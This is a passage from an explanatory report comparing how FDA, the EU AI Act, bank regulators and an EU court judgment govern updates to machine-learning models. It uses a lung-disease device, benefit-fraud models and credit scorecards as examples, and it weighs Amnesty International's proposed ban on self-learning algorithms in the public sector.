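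| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, out of 83 patients with the disease | 34 | 37 |
| Correctly cleared, out of 217 with other lung diseases | 188 | 191 |

The two versions gave different results for only ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was right for eight of them and version 1 for the other two, which gives version 2 a compatibility score of 220 / 222, or 99.1%. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the update may not have improved the program. Both versions detected only about 12% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, which suggests the new features did not help with early disease.

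The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimums as version 1, which were to detect more than 30% of cases and correctly clear more than 80% of the other patients. It also had to show that it was not much worse than version 1. IMVARIA had set the allowed loss at 10 percentage points, so with enough test patients, a later version whose true detection rate was 32% instead of 41% could in principle pass. The 95% confidence interval for version 2's change in detection ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so it would also have met a limit of 2 points. But the allowed loss matters for every future update, and 10 points is a lot for a program that already misses more than half the cases.

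IMVARIA tested version 2 on the same patients as version 1. This makes the comparison more precise, and reusing the test data once probably does little harm. In its guidance, FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data many times to explain how they will keep the results from becoming misleading.

Fibresolve is a good example of a feature added under a plan, but it is not a self-learning model. Its developers made one planned change and then locked the program again.

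### How many devices learn after release

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports a study that found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Almarie and colleagues found them for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The two studies probably used different device lists or criteria. If they had used the same ones, only 15 of the other 626 devices would have had a plan, even though FDA issued its final guidance on these plans just before 2025 began.

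Neither figure counts devices that learn, because a plan may cover one update in three years, or compatibility with a new scanner. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues explain in *AEGIS* (2026) that companies generally lock their models after authorisation. More than 1,500 machine-learning devices had FDA authorisation by June 2026. Probably very few of them change their own weights in use, though none of these studies includes a count.

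Public information about the plans is also sometimes incomplete. In the study that RAPS describes, only 72% of the 43 plans came with information on all four points the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users.

### The EU AI Act: duties that continue

The EU's AI Act relies more on duties that last as long as a system is in use. It bans some uses of AI and permits "high-risk" systems subject to extensive duties. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. A model that selects benefit claims for checking would probably count as high-risk.

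The bans already apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as benefit and credit models, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

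Article 111 exempts most systems already on the market by the relevant date until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This gives a bank a reason to leave an outdated model alone, since a major improvement could subject the model to the full set of duties.

The Act divides duties between a provider, which develops a system or has one developed and puts its own name on it, and a deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own model is both. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its performance throughout its life. Both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs for at least six months, which would have been too short for many of the Dutch parents. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, but this describes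 the system, not each claimant's score.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily.

Article 15 requires the provider of a system that continues to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A benefit agency could do so by checking some claims at random and using them in training. The wording leaves a gap, because an agency might argue that its model does not "continue to learn" if staff retrain it by hand between releases. The model's selections would still shape the training data in the same way, as they did at Toeslagen.

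### When a planned update becomes a new system

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must check, in a conformity assessment, that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance. A change in the system's intended purpose also counts. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

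The monthly reweighting therefore needs no new assessment if the agency planned it. An unplanned new feature, such as age, is harder to classify. Adding age would probably count as a substantial modification if it made the model less accurate for some group or introduced a bias that the first assessment had not considered, but it might not count if it changed hardly anything. Afdideh and colleagues find that the meaning of "substantial modification" is still unclear. The Act also does not specify how precise a plan must be, so an agency might try to cover almost any change with a sentence about "regular improvements".

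This matters more than it would at FDA, because an agency normally carries out the conformity assessment of a benefit model itself. It writes the plan, judges whether the plan is adequate and later decides whether an update fits the plan. A supervisory authority may investigate afterwards, but no outside official has to approve the plan first.

A customer can also become a provider. If a city buys a benefit model and its own data scientist adds age as an input, the change may be a substantial modification. Article 25 would then make the city the provider, with all the provider's duties, and the original supplier would have to cooperate and share the necessary information. A city that wants to make such changes should therefore get the supplier to include them in its plan, or have staff who could take over the whole model.

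Medical devices in Europe must also comply with the Medical Devices Regulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, and that manufacturers often sell fixed models to avoid the cost. The reform would introduce change control plans like the American ones. These plans would cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and manufacturers of the most innovative devices often cannot foresee them.

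### Monitoring without fixed thresholds

Neither FDA nor the AI Act sets a general figure for how far performance may fall before somebody must act. Afdideh and colleagues designed a system with explicit rules for this and tested it on a sepsis model. The model's first version detected 72.3% of cases. A later candidate detected only 70.2%, so the system sent it to doctors for review, because the rules allowed a fall of no more than 1.5 percentage points. The system would have rejected outright any candidate that detected less than 65%. The researchers stress that these thresholds are only illustrative and that a real company would have to justify its own.

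They also measured how well their drift score could distinguish patients at one hospital from patients at another. Its AUROC was 0.82 with batches of 25 patients and 1.00 with batches of 100 or more. At the chosen threshold, it needed batches of about 500 to detect the difference every time. The score is based only on patients' features, so it would not detect a change in what the same symptoms mean.

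FDA's own database of adverse events has a similar gap. It records individual incidents, and no one has to report a gradual fall in accuracy. A model could miss a few more patients each month without any single case looking unusual.

### Banks: judgment instead of permission

American bank regulators do not approve each change to a credit model. From 2011 their guidance, SR 11-7, called for banks to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April 2026 and dropped the annual minimum for reviews. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the regulators would ask for information on how banks use AI, so the rules may change again.

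The new guidance treats recalibration as an ordinary response to poor performance. If a model's results deviate meaningfully from what the bank expected, the bank generally considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. The bank decides which deviations are meaningful. It should be stricter with models that affect large portfolios or serve an important purpose, and can do much less for those it considers immaterial.

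The credit scorecard's monthly reweighting could go ahead within limits the validator had approved beforehand. Changing the scorecard's use of age would call for more thorough validation, since it would alter the design. The guidance does not bind banks, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

American lending law is stricter about age than the model guidance. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but may not count it against an applicant aged 62 or over. A scorecard could meet this rule in September and break it in October if the monthly program lowered the weight for older applicants. The bank would have to constrain that weight or check it after every update. A lender that refuses a loan must also be able to give the applicant specific reasons, so it has to know which version it used to score her application.

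European rules are tighter for the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. A euro-area bank needs its supervisor's permission to make a material change to such a model and has to report smaller changes. A 2014 EU regulation classed a change as material if, among other things, it lowered the bank's total risk-weighted credit exposures by at least 1.5%, or those covered by the model by at least 15%. Risk-weighted exposures are loans and other claims, each multiplied by a factor for its risk. In its 2025 guide to internal models, the European Central Bank also expects banks that use machine learning to be able to explain their models and justify their complexity.

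British banks likewise need permission to make material changes to their capital models. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises them, has also expected banks permitted to use these models to apply its broader principles to all their models. The principles call for continuing, independent challenge. A bank can classify a model as complex because it is hard to interpret, and examine it more closely.

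The EU's percentages protect the bank's solvency, not its customers. If the monthly reweighting made 200 borrowers look riskier and 200 others look safer by the same amount, the total might hardly move. The change could count as minor even though the bank would treat 400 people differently.

### Air passengers: no unsupervised changes

The EU Court of Justice set a firmer limit in June 2022, in case C-817/19. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the rules authorities use to screen air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. An EU directive allows a program to compare passengers' booking data with "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this word rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

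The court's second reason was that if nobody can understand why a program selected a particular passenger, she may be unable to challenge the decision effectively in court. This concern also applies to an opaque model that never changes.

The monthly reweighting would therefore be illegal for passenger screening if the program put new weights into use by itself. The judgment seems to allow a program to propose weights if an official examines them before release, though a signature alone would probably not be enough. An official can see what has changed in a model with three weights and ask why, but if the model had ten million, she could check the test results but not the criteria, and the court's second objection would remain.

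Adding age would be a human decision, so it would not break the rule against unsupervised changes. The authority would still have to show that the new criterion was necessary and did not discriminate. FDA takes nearly the opposite approach. It readily accepts reweighting within limits and is more cautious about new inputs, because it mainly asks whether the device still works safely, whereas the court asked whether officials had decided on the criteria the state uses to single people out.

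The judgment interprets one directive and does not by itself prohibit self-learning benefit or credit models. It also does not require authorities to freeze their criteria, because the directive requires regular reviews of them.

### Should public bodies be allowed to use self-learning models?

Amnesty International proposes a much wider ban on self-learning algorithms in the public sector "at the point of deployment". It would cover decisions with legal effect, decisions and actions that affect people's rights and freedoms, and those with a major impact on society. Selecting a benefit claim for a check would fall under the second category, because the check can delay a family's money even if the official finds nothing wrong.

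One argument for the ban is that a person should be responsible for changes to the rules. When an agency changes a rule, someone normally decides to do so and can be asked to defend the decision. But if a program raises the weight for a recent change of income from 0.5 to 1.1, perhaps nobody has decided that people whose income recently changed deserve more suspicion. Amnesty International considers this incompatible with legality and good governance.

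*Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, published by the European digital rights network EDRi, warns that a self-learning system can amplify biases, whether or not anyone intended them. The Dutch evidence does not establish whether this happened at Toeslagen, but it can happen, especially when an agency checks only the people its model selects.

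A ban would also be easier to enforce than a duty to supervise. An inspector can compare the hash of the model in use with that of the approved version without understanding how either model works. To check whether an official properly reviewed an update, the inspector has to know what the official looked at and whether she could have refused it.

The main objection to freezing a model is that frozen models also get worse. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes how changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement gradually reduce a frozen model's accuracy. Benefit models have the same problem when the law changes, as France's Caf found with a model that predated two reforms. Suppose the invented agency checks 400 claims a month and 30% of them are incorrect. If that share falls to 22% because the model is out of date, the agency finds 32 fewer errors a month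 and checks 32 more people whose claims were correct. Freezing a model can also preserve a bias that later data would have corrected.

This reply works against a ban on all updates, but less well against a ban on updates that no person has approved. An agency could train a new version on recent claims, test it, have someone approve it and then use it unchanged until the next release. It would lose only the ability to adapt between releases. That loss is small for an agency that gets a few hundred labels a month. It could be large for a card company that faces new kinds of fraud every day, but Amnesty International's proposal covers only the public sector.

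It is unclear whether the proposal would allow this compromise. Amnesty International defines self-learning algorithms as those that change how they work without a person explicitly programming the change. Every retrained model fits this definition, because no one sets the new weights by hand. Amnesty also applies the term to the Toeslagen model, whose developers chose the indicators and which apparently changed in steps several months apart. But the phrase "at the point of deployment" could mean that an agency may use machine learning to develop a version as long as that version stays fixed in use. A legislator would have to choose between these readings, because the first would prohibit nearly all models trained on new data and the second would mainly prohibit continuous updating.

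The second reading is easier to defend for benefit checks because it ensures a human decision about each version with little loss of accuracy. It would not have fixed Amsterdam's Smart Check, which wrongly flagged some groups more often than others even though it did not change during its pilot. Besides the ban, Amnesty International calls for binding human rights assessments, a public register of algorithms and a ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people for possible fraud.

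### What developers have to understand

A developer can document an update thoroughly, saving the weights, the test results and the approval form, and still not know why the model now selects different people. The four sets of rules differ in how much they require beyond these records.

| Rules | What someone has to understand | What records have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | How each planned change affects safety and performance, including for different groups of patients | Data, retraining methods, test results and released versions |
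| AI Act | What the system can and cannot do, and how to interpret its output | Logged events, planned changes and monitoring results |
| American bank guidance | Whether the design and assumptions suit the purpose, and where the model becomes unreliable | The models in use, validation findings and exceptions |
| Passenger-data judgment | Why the program selected a particular person | How officials processed the data and reviewed each match |

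FDA judges these changes mostly by performance. Fibresolve's new part is a vision transformer, a large neural network that nobody can understand by reading its weights, and IMVARIA has not made the full design public. The company could still satisfy its plan by showing that the new version met the original performance minimums and worked about as well as the old one.

The bank guidance calls for more insight into the model's design, but it also says that a theoretical account may not be practical for every model. When it isn't, a validator can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. Because the guidance is not enforceable, its wording matters less than a bank's willingness to withdraw a model that nobody understands.

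The AI Act focuses more on the people who use and oversee a system than on how well its developers understand its weights. It will also give people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them. An agency could meet this duty by explaining the current version to a claimant, without telling her why last month's version would have treated her differently.

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to remove update opacity. FDA comes closest by suggesting that companies consider, among other questions, whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model and tell doctors about any clinically meaningful differences. For Fibresolve, this would identify the ten test patients whose results changed, but not explain why they changed. For the monthly scorecard, the developer could also give the reasons by subtracting last month's weights from this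 month's.
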